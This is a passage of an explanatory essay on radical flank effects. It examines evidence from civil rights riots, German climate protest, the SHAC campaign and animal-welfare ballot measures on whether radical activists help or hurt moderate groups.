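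By these estimates, a centrally led campaign with a 30 per cent chance of substantial gains in a year without terrorism would have a chance of about 90 per cent in a year with it. Such a large estimated effect calls for caution, especially as few observations can have combined terrorism with central leadership. Each occurred in just under a third of the years, so if the two were unrelated, only about 30 observations would have had both.

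Belgioioso and colleagues also describe individual cases, such as Albania in late 1990, where crowds attacked public buildings and lynched police officers, and the communist leader Ramiz Alia warned of anarchy. A new opposition party condemned the violence and offered to continue peaceful talks. Alia met its leaders, dismissed five politburo members and promised multiparty elections. He was under other pressure too, since communist governments had been falling across Eastern Europe for a year.

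In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil parties of the 1970s could not organise a coherent mass movement or keep their supporters. The Tamil Tigers, who began as a violent fringe, replaced them and fought a civil war that lasted decades. The government would have gained little from a deal with moderates who couldn't restrain the Tigers.

*Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper whose examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that weak radical groups are more useful to moderates, while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and confuse its message. In the experiment by Baron and colleagues, by contrast, firms offered more when the threat was greater, but the experiment assumed that the moderates could always provide protection. The Sri Lankan case shows how strong radicals can take that ability away. The most useful radicals may be those who can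 hurt the target but whose supporters the moderates can still win over.

Authorities may also settle for less than the moderates asked for. A 1978 study by Carol McClurg Muller, which Belgioioso and colleagues cite, found that attacks on people and property in the civil rights era made American authorities more willing to offer short-term symbolic reassurance. If a commission of inquiry would calm a city as well as a housing law, authorities can concede less by appointing one.

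### Whether radicals cause success or respond to it

All these comparisons are open to reverse causation. Groups may turn radical because the moderates are losing and peaceful methods seem useless, or because the moderates are winning and much larger changes look possible. Either way, radical activity would be correlated with how well the moderates do, even if it had no effect on them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, radicals have no effect. Fifty campaigns are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and 50 are weak, with a 40 per cent chance. Radicals appear in 40 of the 100.

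| Where radicals appear | Success with radicals | Success without radicals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strong campaigns and 30 weak ones | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| 30 strong campaigns and 10 weak ones | 28 of 40 (70%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |

In the first row, radicals seem to do harm, and the gap of 17 percentage points is slightly larger than the one Chenoweth and Schock found. In the second row, radicals who provide no benefit seem to help by the same amount.

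Failure can produce radicals. In South Africa, leaders of the African National Congress took up arms after the state had crushed one peaceful campaign after another, partly because they feared that more militant groups would overtake them. Chenoweth and Schock call reverse causation perhaps the most troubling problem in their own study. Small campaigns may turn to violence to make up for their size, in which case violence is not the reason they are small. In the American civil rights movement, success may have produced radicals, since some of the most militant organisations appeared after Congress had passed the main laws.

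Researchers can reduce the problem by checking which came first. Chenoweth and Schock chose case studies in which the armed group either existed before the peaceful campaign or emerged at the height of participation, so low turnout could not have produced it. Belgioioso and colleagues checked that terrorist attacks came before any concession in the same year. But radicals who expect a deal can attack before it is signed, to claim a share of the credit or to wreck it. The attack would then come before the concession even though the prospect of the concession had caused it.

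## When radical groups discredit moderates

Suppose activists break into a chicken farm at night and burn down an empty barn. The next day's news covers the fire and hardly mentions how the hens live. A farm lobby says that this is what animal activists are like. Reporters call a group that wants to ban cages and ask whether it condemns the arson. A legislator who had agreed to meet the group cancels, and the group may also lose some supporters, although it had nothing to do with the fire.

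Guilt by association does this much damage only if four things happen after the radical act. Coverage has to focus on the act, opponents have to treat the movement as one body, moderates have to answer for what the radicals did, and supporters or officials have to back away. If each step happened 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, moderates would suffer after only about 24 per cent of such acts. People could therefore dislike radicals very consistently even if moderates were harmed only occasionally.

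The steps are probably not independent, since a newspaper that dwells on the arson is also likely to lump the groups together. If each of the four steps had a 90 per cent chance of happening among readers of a hostile paper and a 40 per cent chance among readers of a friendly one, the moderates would lose support among about 66 per cent of the hostile paper's readers and under 3 per cent of the friendly paper's.

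### When the act becomes the story

Omar Wasow, whose work on American voting in the 1960s was discussed earlier, also studied how newspapers covered Black-led protests in that period. He took a random sample of 500 protests and collected 3,213 articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful protests as in articles about protests where the protesters had used violence, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles about the violent protests. Among articles that used the word "store", 46 per cent of those about peaceful protests were about a boycott or sit-in at a shop, while 77 per cent of those about violent protests also used the word "riot".

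Police behaviour made less difference to the wording. Newspapers still wrote mostly about rights when the police attacked peaceful protesters, and about disorder when protesters were violent and the police held back. Some of the wording about disorder is unavoidable, because a report of a shooting has to use the word "shot", and word counts don't measure how much space reporters gave to the protesters' grievances. Violence by protesters did get more attention, as the *New York Times* ran more and longer articles about it, closer to the front page.

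Hendrik Meyer and colleagues at the University of Hamburg found a similar divide in German coverage of climate protest. According to Climate Matters, which the same research team runs, news outlets of all kinds presented Last Generation, the group that blocked roads, mainly in terms of extremism and criminality. Fridays for Future usually appeared in connection with its demands and political goals. Most journalists focused on the radicals' acts but did not take the second step of associating the moderates with them.

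Some news outlets condemned moderate climate groups as well as radical ones. Right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protest as crime, and conservative papers such as *Bild* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* used angry language even about Fridays for Future. They might have done so even if the more radical Last Generation had never existed. Meyer and colleagues compared coverage of the two groups, which can't show how one group changed coverage of the other.

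The German study of news articles and readers' comments described earlier compares the periods before and after Last Generation appeared. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future on the right-leaning *Welt* fell by about 39 per cent once the blockades began, with no such fall on the left-leaning *Zeit*. They don't count this one-off drop as a radical flank effect, because they were looking for a change in the trend. But the drop would fit if *Welt* readers had started to hold the blockades against the whole movement, or if something else had turned them against climate activists early in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the first blockades, and energy prices soared.

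Texts about Last Generation were much angrier than texts about Fridays for Future, so anger seemed a likely way for the damage to spread. Each extra level of anger in the previous month's protest coverage went with 29 per cent lower odds of a more favourable article about Fridays for Future. But anger in coverage of Fridays for Future's own marches had the same effect as anger in coverage of the blockades, so the radicals were not a special source of harm.

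A British experiment gives more direct evidence that the choice of news source matters. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes* reports that sample BBC coverage of a wave of disruptive protests increased people's support for activism, while sample *Daily Mail* coverage of the same protests decreased it. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier research, including the experiments by Simpson and colleagues in which radicals helped moderates, described the radicals in neutral language, whereas real coverage often passes judgement on them. A moderate group facing a hostile press may therefore benefit less than those experiments suggest, or be harmed.

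### Whom people blame

Extreme protest reliably reduces public support for the people who carry it out. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. In all six, people supported a movement less when its members used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported the movement's central cause less.

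People who agreed with the activists' cause reacted in much the same way. Nittle (2021), in a Stanford article also called *The Activist's Dilemma*, describes how conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who had blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who had stopped carloads of his supporters from reaching a rally. Feinberg and colleagues argue that people judge the act immoral, feel less for the activists, see them as less like themselves, and so support them less.

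The dilemma in the title is that the same acts also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists may not see this as a dilemma. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists expected such tactics to increase public support.

Two of the three researchers, Feinberg and Willer, later worked with Simpson on the experiments in which violent tactics made a moderate group slightly more popular. The two sets of results are compatible, as the West German scandal experiment suggests. In the earlier experiments, people judged the movement whose members had behaved badly, while in the later ones they judged a separate, named group that had behaved well. Radicals therefore harm a moderate group most when people think only of "the movement", as a voter might when deciding on a ballot measure about cages.

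On climate change, support for the cause has often held up better than it did in those six experiments. In the British experiment by Nylund and colleagues described earlier, the radical protest turned people against the activists but also made them more concerned about climate change and readier to act on it. Anthropocene Magazine quotes Nylund as suggesting that so many people now accept climate change as urgent that their support survives their dislike of the protesters. People judged the activists just as harshly for blockading a fossil fuel company's headquarters, a more fitting target, as for blockading shops. However, the larger French experiment described earlier did find a loss of support for climate policies.

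For *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens had 1,698 people in Germany each read one of three versions of a realistic newspaper report in June 2023. The report described a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters either gathered in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street until an angry driver tried to pull one of them away. Average support for the protesters' actions, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blocked street and 5.6 for the version with the driver.

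People rated the blockade lower, but their support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three versions. Their feelings towards Fridays for Future, Last Generation and climate activists in general also barely differed, nor did their willingness to vote for each of the main parties.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants were more left-wing than the country as a whole, and their average rating of the blockade was almost exactly at the middle of the scale, so they were lukewarm about the tactic rather than outraged. With about 566 readers for each version, the test would have missed a gain or loss of 0.14 standard deviations roughly half the time. Moderates gained that much in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23 per cent later said that the protesters had blocked a street. Last Generation's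 members had also been gluing themselves to roads for more than a year by then, so one more report may have done little to change what people already thought of climate activists.

The driver's attack did not help the protesters either. Wasow argues that news coverage helped the civil rights movement when marchers stayed peaceful and the police or white mobs attacked them. Joly and colleagues expected the driver's attack to have a similar effect but found none, and Green Party voters rated the protesters' actions lower when he intervened. But the researchers kept the violence mild for ethical reasons, and a scuffle with a motorist is far less violent than state troopers beating marchers at Selma, Alabama, in 1965.

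Radical protest may damage support for a specific demand more than support for a broad cause. In the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt describes an experiment with news coverage of two real protests, a road blockade against new motorways in Denmark and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. People who read about a protest were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue than people who read nothing, though their general concern about climate change stayed the same. But those who read about the Danish blockade became more supportive of new motorways.

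Vandeweerdt's result may differ from Joly and colleagues' because Vandeweerdt compared a protest with no protest, while they compared different kinds of protest. If reading about any protest reduces support for its demand, support would have fallen equally in all three of their groups, and their comparison would not have revealed the loss. A larger British trial, Boiled Frogs's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles and compared 2,573 readers with 649 people who read none. It also found that the issue became more prominent in readers' minds.

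Vandeweerdt's result suggests that the effect on moderates depends on what they have in common with the radicals. A Danish charity that wants cheaper trains would probably lose nothing from the motorway blockade. A charity that was quietly lobbying against the same motorway could lose some of its public backing, even if nobody thought worse of the charity itself.

Researchers disagree about which part of the public reacts most. Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* reports survey experiments in Germany in which peaceful demonstrations increased sympathy for the climate movement, while blockades and attacks on artworks reduced it, mainly among people on the left. People on the right already had little sympathy for the movement. Support for climate policy did not change. Among the German newspaper commenters, however, it was readers of the right-leaning paper who turned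 against Fridays for Future after coverage of Last Generation.

Both findings could be right, because Schürmann measured support for the movement, while Mayrhofer and colleagues measured support for its moderate wing. The blockades may disappoint left-leaning people and lead them to prefer Fridays for Future, while right-leaning people may see no difference between the groups. If so, the moderates gain support among people who mostly agreed with them already and lose it among those they still have to persuade.

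### Voters after the riots

Unlike these experiments, Wasow's study examined election results, using the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent Black-led protest with similar counties further away, focusing on those where at least 90 per cent of residents were white. Exposure to peaceful protest was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the Democratic vote share, and exposure to violent protest with a fall of between 2.2 and 5.4 points, depending on the data and method.

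Riots may have broken out in places that were already moving towards the Republicans. To address this problem, Wasow used rainfall, because rain tends to keep people off the streets. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent. Rainfall in the week after the assassination was related to how counties voted in November, but rainfall in the days before it, or later in April when few protests took place, was not.

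By this method, the violence lowered the Democratic vote share in the affected counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. A simpler comparison of the same elections puts the loss at 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate reflects only riots that bad weather could have prevented, and it depends on one week's rain having no other connection with the vote. Even the smaller loss could have mattered in a close race. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's violence, moving about two points in affected counties from Richard Nixon back to the Democrats, and Hubert Humphrey beat Nixon in about 75 per cent of the simulations.

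Humphrey had been a leading sponsor of the Civil Rights Act, so his defeat deprived moderate civil rights organisations of an ally in the White House, whatever they had gained in donations.

Wasow's evidence is weakest on the steps between protest and voting. He shows that violent protest was followed by front-page headlines and congressional speeches about riots, and that nearby counties voted differently. He had no county-level record of what people read or watched, so he could not test whether the news changed their votes. In his monthly data, violent protest also did not reliably predict later public concern about law and order, although the two rose and fell so closely together that monthly figures may be too coarse to show which came first.

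The political scientist Ryan Enos, interviewed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying these results to the present because racial attitudes have changed a great deal and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. His research with Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands also shows that riots don't always push voters to the right. Voting on some local education measures became more liberal after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

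### Disowning the radicals

Moderates have little control over what radicals do or how newspapers report it, but they have more control over how they reply when asked whether they are on the same side. In the Texas women's movement, discussed earlier, moderates seem to have benefited from disowning radicals. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied the movement's campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the state constitution between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. They conclude that conflict within the movement helped open a political system that had been largely closed to the campaigners.

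Texas voters approved the amendment in 1972. We can't say how much the moderates' distancing from radicals contributed, because we can't observe what would have happened if they had kept quiet. Congress sent the federal Equal Rights Amendment to the states in the same year, and politicians who were coming to support equal rights anyway may simply have preferred to deal with the group they were most comfortable being associated with in public.

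The Austrian experiment described earlier, in which radicals helped only those moderates who distanced themselves, doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to read about different responses by the moderates. It is the best evidence that disassociation helps, but it concerns public opinion. The claim that disassociation wins over officials still depends on histories like the one from Texas.

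Disavowing radicals can also fail because the public doesn't hear about it. The farm lobby in the example has no reason to mention that the anti-cage group condemned the fire, and a newspaper that treats all activists as criminals may not print the group's statement. Such statements may matter less in a large movement. Social Change Lab, whose Just Stop Oil survey found a small gain for Friends of the Earth, thinks radicals may help most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart.

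Sometimes moderates give up part of their demand to distance themselves from radicals. Nittle recounts that after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, some Republican lawmakers distanced themselves from the rioters by changing their position on whether the election had been fair and voting to certify the result. They were rejecting the rioters' demand as well as their tactics, since the rioters had wanted them to refuse to certify. In the same way, an anti-cage group frightened by the arson might retreat to asking for clearer labels on eggs. A survey might then find the group as popular as ever, even though the arson had led it to stop asking for a cage ban.

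### Violence and other moral limits

In their 2025 review of research on radical flanks, Chamberlain and Madsen examined when radicals help moderates and when they hurt them. Climate Matters reports that they found many positive effects, and that the outcome depended strongly on the radicals' tactics. When radicals use violence, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", and the backlash often reaches moderates too. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't think their actions have crossed a moral line, as violence against people does.

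The American elections fit this rule, but the earlier experiments, in which a violent group made moderates more popular, do not. One likely reason is that participants in the experiments read about two named groups and were told clearly which one had been violent, all within a few minutes, while people watching a riot on television just see a crowd. If that is the explanation, violence makes guilt by association more damaging, but moderates are less likely to share the guilt when people can tell them apart from the violent group.

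Chamberlain and Madsen also found that radicals usually affected moderates. This is surprising because the French experiment, Kane's replication of the British one and the Berlin protest experiment did not find a clear change in support for moderates. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, which may have made unchanged opinion look rarer than it is.

The idea of a moral line is also hard to test if people decide where it lies only after seeing the results. Meyer believes that Last Generation's actions had rather negative effects in Germany, and suggests that blocking cars, a "sacred cow" there, may have been as much of a transgression as violence is elsewhere. That may be true, but if any tactic that backfires counts as crossing the line, the rule can never be proved wrong. A fair test would first measure how immoral people find a tactic, then see what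 happens to the moderates. Joly and colleagues came close to this. Their German participants clearly thought less of a protest that blocked a street, but their feelings towards Fridays for Future did not change, though a year of real blockades may already have damaged them.

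## Animal welfare: demands for abolition and the reforms that were won

Animal advocates have argued for decades about how much to ask for. The mildest demand is larger cages. Bolder campaigns seek to ban cages, ban factory farms or close slaughterhouses, and the boldest seek to end all human use of animals.

*Moderate vs. Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2020) divides animal advocacy groups into welfarists and abolitionists. Welfarists, such as the Humane Society of the United States, want farms to treat animals better and people to eat less meat. Abolitionists, such as People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the French group L214, want everyone to stop using animals. Welfarists worry that calls for abolition put people off, and some abolitionists think welfare reforms do more harm than good.

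### Do reforms entrench animal farming?

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, is the best-known critic of reform. *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms* (Harris, Ladak and Mathur, 2022) summarises two of his arguments. He argues that people who hear about reforms may conclude that farmers now treat animals well, and so object less to farming. He also argues that reforms reinforce what he calls "the property paradigm", in which an animal's economic value counts for more than its interests. The paper also mentions a parallel from research on the death penalty, where some evidence suggests that regulation encouraged death sentences by easing jurors' sense of responsibility. Shoppers might likewise feel less responsible for how hens are treated when they buy eggs labelled cage-free.

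Defenders of reform expect the opposite, because news of a reform may convince people that others care about animals and that change is possible, and so make them more willing to support the next step. Part of this dispute is moral, since someone who believes that killing animals is always wrong may refuse to campaign for kinder farms even if such campaigns would hasten abolition. But researchers can test the disagreement about consequences.

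Harris and colleagues gave each of 1,520 Americans one of three short articles, about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or, for the control group, traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions on a 7-point scale about their opposition to animal farming, including whether they would support bans on slaughterhouses and on animal farming.

People who had read about reforms scored 0.14 points higher than the control group. The difference could be chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.07 points lower to 0.35 points higher, which is good evidence against a large drop in opposition. These readers were also less likely than the control group to believe that farmers treat animals well, the opposite of what Francione feared. Their support for further reforms, such as better conditions for pigs, was 0.19 points higher, a difference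 that was barely statistically significant.

The article about battery cages had slightly larger effects, raising opposition to farming by 0.23 points and support for further reforms by 0.25. An article about going cage-free inevitably reminds readers that most hens have been living in cages, so its readers may have reacted more to the cages than to the promises. Francione's argument is about the long run, though, and reading one article is not the same as seeing reassuring labels on egg boxes for years.

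### Asking people to give up meat

In 2019, Espinosa and Treich tested the effect of abolitionist messages on 307 participants, most of them students, at the University of Rennes. One group read a text that urged people to eat fewer animal products and avoid those from intensive farms. Another read the same text with a different title and last paragraph, which urged people to stop eating animal products altogether. A third group read nothing. Everyone could then give money to an animal charity, sign two real petitions and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based diets.

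One of the petitions called for a ban on intensive chicken farming, a demand a moderate group might make. About 65 per cent of all participants signed it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as how much meat they ate, Espinosa and Treich estimate that the abolitionist text lowered the share who signed by 16.5 percentage points, while the welfarist text made almost no difference. The abolitionist text also lowered the share who signed the other petition, for daily vegetarian options in schools, by about 13 points.

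Both texts made people less inclined to justify eating meat. Espinosa and Treich suggest that the abolitionist text persuaded its readers but also irritated them, because people often resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom.

The result is fragile. Without the adjustments, the abolitionist text had no statistically significant effect on a combined score for all four actions. Everyone in a session also received the same treatment, and there were only five sessions per treatment, so one or two unusual sessions could have affected the result.

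It also fits poorly with the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, in which support for the moderates was, if anything, slightly higher after people read about peaceful abolitionists. But those participants only learned that the abolitionists existed, whereas readers of the French text were told to change their own diet. People may resist an extreme demand more when they would have to comply with it themselves. If so, abolitionists would do less harm to a cage ban by lobbying a government than by handing out leaflets about veganism.

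### Cage-free eggs

Cage-free campaigns ask companies to promise to buy eggs only from hens kept outside cages, usually by a set date. Harris and colleagues, citing the charity Compassion in World Farming, report that over a hundred companies had made this promise, including Unilever, Nestlé and Aldi. McDonald's, Costco and Taco Bell had also made commitments by 2018, according to CBS News' *Proposition 12, Farm Animal Space Minimum, Passes* (2018). The number of hens that leave cages is a better measure of what companies have conceded than the number of promises, because a promise costs a company little until the deadline.

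The campaigns fit the idea that companies concede when refusing becomes too costly, but the pressure need not have come from a radical flank. *Protests Intervention Report* (Adleberg, 2018), a review for Animal Charity Evaluators, distinguishes two styles of protest. Groups such as Direct Action Everywhere and Collectively Free often disrupted places that support the use of animals, while The Humane League and Mercy For Animals often held silent protests aimed at particular corporations.

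A group that runs its own protests can credibly promise a company that the pressure will stop, which the moderates in the earlier cost example could not do. Direct Action Everywhere wants to end the use of animals, so a company had little reason to expect that going cage-free would keep the group's activists away. If the radicals sped up the pledges, companies that suffered more disruption should have signed sooner than similar companies that suffered less. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates of protests and pledges.

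Companies also had to consider the law and their customers. In 2008 California voters passed Proposition 2, which barred the state's farmers from keeping hens, veal calves and breeding pigs in pens so small that the animals could hardly move. A study of supermarket scanner data from San Francisco and Oakland, cited by Harris and colleagues, found that news coverage of the measure probably increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other kinds. Promising to buy cage-free eggs was a small concession for a company that expected its customers to want them or the law to require them.

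### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Radical activists had a much clearer effect on companies in the British campaign Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC). It aimed to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, the largest animal testing laboratory in Europe. Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, date the campaign from 1999 to 2014 and describe a mixture of lawful and unlawful activity. Some activists openly held protests and sit-ins, while a covert wing attacked the laboratory's executives and sabotaged its property. Both groups made the same demand, that the laboratory close, and differed only in their tactics.

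The sociologist Rune Ellefsen interviewed moderate activists and Huntingdon executives to find out how the covert attacks affected everyone else. His paper *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018) traces the effects on companies, the public and the state. These effects differed sharply, according to *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*, Faunalytics' summary of the paper for animal advocates.

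The attacks worked best on companies. Many of Huntingdon's business partners cut ties with it, and its share price fell. The partners often gave ethical reasons, but people at Huntingdon told Ellefsen that most had left because they feared becoming targets. Huntingdon had a motive to prefer this explanation, because the alternative was that its partners agreed with its critics. But businesses began to deal with Huntingdon again when the authorities weakened the campaign, which supports the explanation. Companies with a real ethical objection would have had less reason to return.

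Public approval of SHAC fell as the violence increased. The open activists officially kept their distance from the covert wing but did not condemn it, and the public mostly failed to tell the two apart. The government could therefore crack down with little opposition. Because the covert wing was hard to catch, the police went after the organisers of the open campaign, who ended up at greater risk than some of the people carrying out the attacks. *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC* (Ellefsen, 2016) links the campaign's collapse to changes in the legal conditions the activists faced.

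The moderates knew this might happen. Some thought the attacks were harming the campaign, but its organisers recognised that the attacks made SHAC seem far more dangerous than it was, and that this fear drove companies away. Condemning the attacks would have protected the organisers but weakened the threat. Moderates in the Texas women's movement had an easier choice, since they seem to have gained from disowning radicals without giving up much.

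SHAC is weak evidence that extreme demands help milder ones. The companies gave in to the campaign's own demand that they abandon Huntingdon, and no welfare group used the threat to negotiate a compromise such as better conditions for laboratory animals. The companies' concessions also lasted only as long as they were frightened.

### The Grand National

Animal Rising, a British group that uses nonviolent direct action, wants to end the use of animals for food and entertainment. On 15 April 2023, its activists went onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. The group appeared in more than 400 media articles in one day, and its representatives received more than 60 interview invitations. Donations and sign-ups rose sharply.

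Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 members of the public before the protest and 1,720 after it, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. As in the Just Stop Oil survey, the researchers checked whether people who had become more aware of the group had also changed their opinions.

People who had heard more about the protest said they had thought more about animal welfare in the past week. But they became more negative about vegans and less likely to agree that society has a broken relationship with animals, or that it needs to change how it treats animals used for food and entertainment. These negative shifts occurred only among people who already had rather unfavourable views about animals. Those with very favourable views became more sympathetic, but there were far fewer of them.

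These links don't prove that the protest changed anyone's mind, but Social Change Lab also ran an experiment in which 4,757 participants were given short descriptions of protests, including activists taking sheep from farms and blockading fast-food drive-throughs. Reading these descriptions also worsened attitudes to animal protection, so at least some of the backlash after the Grand National was probably real.

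The negative reaction doesn't seem to have lasted. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* describes a further poll of 1,356 people six months later, in which knowing about the protest was no longer strongly linked to negative views. People were also thinking about animal welfare no more often than they had before the race.

Attitudes to animals in general improved over the six months whether or not people knew about the protest, so something else may account for the change. The protest may still have contributed. Mabli Jones, Social Change Lab's director, suggests in The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* that disruptive protests "may even pave the way" for a change in society's attitudes by starting debate and recruiting activists. The findings concern only the cause and Animal Rising itself, so they can't show whether moderate animal charities gained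 supporters, as Friends of the Earth may have done after the M25 protests.

### Four votes on farm animals

Opinion polls have given campaigners some reason to ask for more than cage bans. In several American surveys between 2017 and 2021, about 39 to 43 per cent of people supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a test of how solid that support was. The researchers gave 700 people brief arguments for and against a ban. Support was 20 per cent, and only 8 per cent among those who also had to explain their answer. In a second survey, 2,698 people all had to explain their answers, and support was 16 per cent.

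Real votes are a tougher test, because opponents have months to make their case.

| Vote | What the measure would do | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 12, 2018 | Ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in tiny cages | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Ban factory farming and make organic guidelines the minimum standard for livestock | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Denver, Ordinance 309, 2024 | Close the city's only slaughterhouse and prohibit new ones | 35.7% | 64.3% |
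| Sonoma County, Measure J, 2024 | Phase out large animal farms within three years | 15.0% | 85.0% |

The California result comes from *Proposition Summary* (2018), a record in UC Law San Francisco's archive of ballot measures. The Sonoma percentages come from Sonoma County's official count (2024), which lists 36,268 votes in favour and 205,985 against. The Denver figures come from the unofficial count in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*.

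The mildest measure passed and the three bolder ones failed, but support did not fall steadily as the demands grew. Closing every slaughterhouse in Denver sounds at least as drastic as phasing out large farms in Sonoma, yet it received more than twice the share of the vote. Denver had one plant, with 160 jobs, and residents could still have bought meat from elsewhere. The Sonoma measure threatened a whole local industry. Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat* reports that opponents raised more than $1.7 million. Their coalition included farmers, businesses and advocates, and many voters presumably knew someone who would be affected.

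Guilt by association may have hurt the measure in Sonoma too. Local News Matters (2024) reported the result alongside criminal charges against an activist and the earlier arrest of Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of Direct Action Everywhere, on suspicion of trespassing at poultry farms. The measure's supporters complained that opponents made misleading claims, such as that it would close 60 organic dairies in a county with only 50 dairies of any kind. The campaigns differed in so many ways that nobody can tell from the results how many votes each measure lost by asking for too much.

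One argument against California's Proposition 12 could have made its cage ban look moderate to voters. The Humane Society of the United States' *California voters overwhelmingly pass the historic Proposition 12 ballot measure into law* (2018) calls the measure the strongest farm animal protection law in the world. But the opposing argument in the official voter guide, published by the California Secretary of State (2018), called it an "outrageous sell-out to the egg industry" because it would allow cages until at least 2022 and give each hen only one square foot of space. Some readers may have decided that a measure criticized as too weak was a sensible compromise, while others may have voted no because they cared about hens.

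Denver also voted on a ban on new fur products that day, which allows a more direct comparison. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that Pro-Animal Future, the group behind the slaughterhouse ban, proposed both measures. In an early count in Axios' *Live election results* (2024), the fur ban had 42 per cent of the vote and the slaughterhouse ban had 35. Contrast should have helped the fur ban, since few people could think it the more extreme of the two, but it lost as well. It might have done even worse alone, but testing that would require a similar city that voted only on fur.

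### A compromise that Swiss voters never saw

The Swiss initiative came closest to getting the authorities to answer a bold demand with a milder offer. The animal protection group Sentience Politics launched it in 2018. It would have limited the number of animals in each barn, applied to imports, and allowed up to 25 years for the transition. It fell well short of abolition, and the Swiss organic farmers' association supported it.

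Stahl (2023), in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert*, explains that the government opposed the initiative but proposed an alternative that would have written the welfare of all animals into the constitution, without the organic guidelines or import rules. Campaigners had got the government to offer part of what they wanted. But both houses of parliament rejected both proposals because most members saw no need for stricter constitutional rules. Opponents of the alternative also feared that it would disadvantage Swiss farmers, since it covered only domestic production.

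Voters therefore had to choose between the bold version and no change, with no middle option to benefit from the compromise effect. Polls looked good for the initiative a little over a month before the vote, but only one canton, Basel-Stadt, voted yes.

Many people who voted no seem to have shared some of the campaigners' concerns. Stahl reports that most voters agreed factory-like fattening farms were unworthy of Switzerland, but most also thought the initiative would raise prices. In a survey of 3,112 eligible voters after the vote, gfs.bern (2022) identified satisfaction with the existing animal protection law as a main theme. This somewhat supports Francione's argument in a country with already strict rules, because opponents could cite past reforms as a reason not to go further.

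### What a heavy defeat does to a demand

After a defeat, campaigners often say that they at least started a debate. *Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022), a statement by the animal welfare charity VIER PFOTEN (Four Paws), called the discussion of Swiss factory farming unprecedented. Stahl reports that the media covered animal husbandry about ten times as much in the weeks before the vote as a year earlier. In Sonoma, the campaigner Cassie King told Potter (*Mixed results for CA measures to end factory farming*) that Measure J had raised the issue's profile and forced the industry to spend millions.

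Opponents saw the Sonoma result as a sign of their own strength. In NorthBay biz's *Lessons from 'J' school*, one of them says that the farming community is "more united than ever". They also note that about 37,000 people signed the petition to hold the vote, slightly more than later voted for the measure, and conclude that the measure lost support during the campaign. That may be true, but some people sign such petitions only because they think voters should decide.

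Media attention doesn't make a demand acceptable. In the Pittsburgh donation experiment, election results changed what people were willing to do in public by changing how many others they thought agreed with them. A lost vote could make a demand seem more or less acceptable, depending on what result people expected. Suppose one Denver politician had assumed that 10 per cent of voters would vote to close the slaughterhouse, and another had seen the national polls and assumed 45 per cent. A result of 36 per cent would make the idea seem more respectable to the first and less so to the second. In Sonoma, where only 15 per cent voted yes, almost any politician would have learned that opposing the measure was safe.

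The effect on milder demands is harder to predict. After an 85 per cent defeat, a county supervisor might conclude that voters oppose any new rules for farms, or might propose a modest rule on cages as something voters could accept.

To help settle this, researchers could tell a random half of people in another farming county about the Sonoma vote, then ask everyone whether they would support a cage ban and how many of their neighbours would. To see whether any effect lasts, they could interview the same people before and after a real vote, both where it is held and in similar places nearby. Later votes would also provide evidence. If defeats make the whole cause seem fringe, cage bans should do worse in places that have already rejected a bolder measure.

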